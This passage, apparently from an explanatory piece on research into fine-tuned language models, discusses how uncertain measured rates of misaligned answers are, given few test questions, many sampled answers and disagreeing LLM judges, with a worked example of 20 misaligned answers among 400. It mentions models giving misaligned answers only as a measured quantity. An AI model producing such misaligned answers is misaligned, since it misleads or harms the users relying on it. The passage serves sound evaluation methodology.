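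The measurements are also uncertain. Researchers usually ask a fine-tuned model a few open questions, sample many answers and have another language model judge them. Judges can disagree about these answers, as they do in tests of refusal, and with so few questions, one or two can strongly affect the overall rate. Suppose a test has eight questions with 50 answers each, and 5 percent of the 400 answers are misaligned. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point. But if all 20 misaligned answers came from two of the questions, the rate would be zero on a test without those questions and 20 percent on a test made up only of similar ones. A difference of a few points between two batch sizes could therefore depend on which questions the researchers asked.
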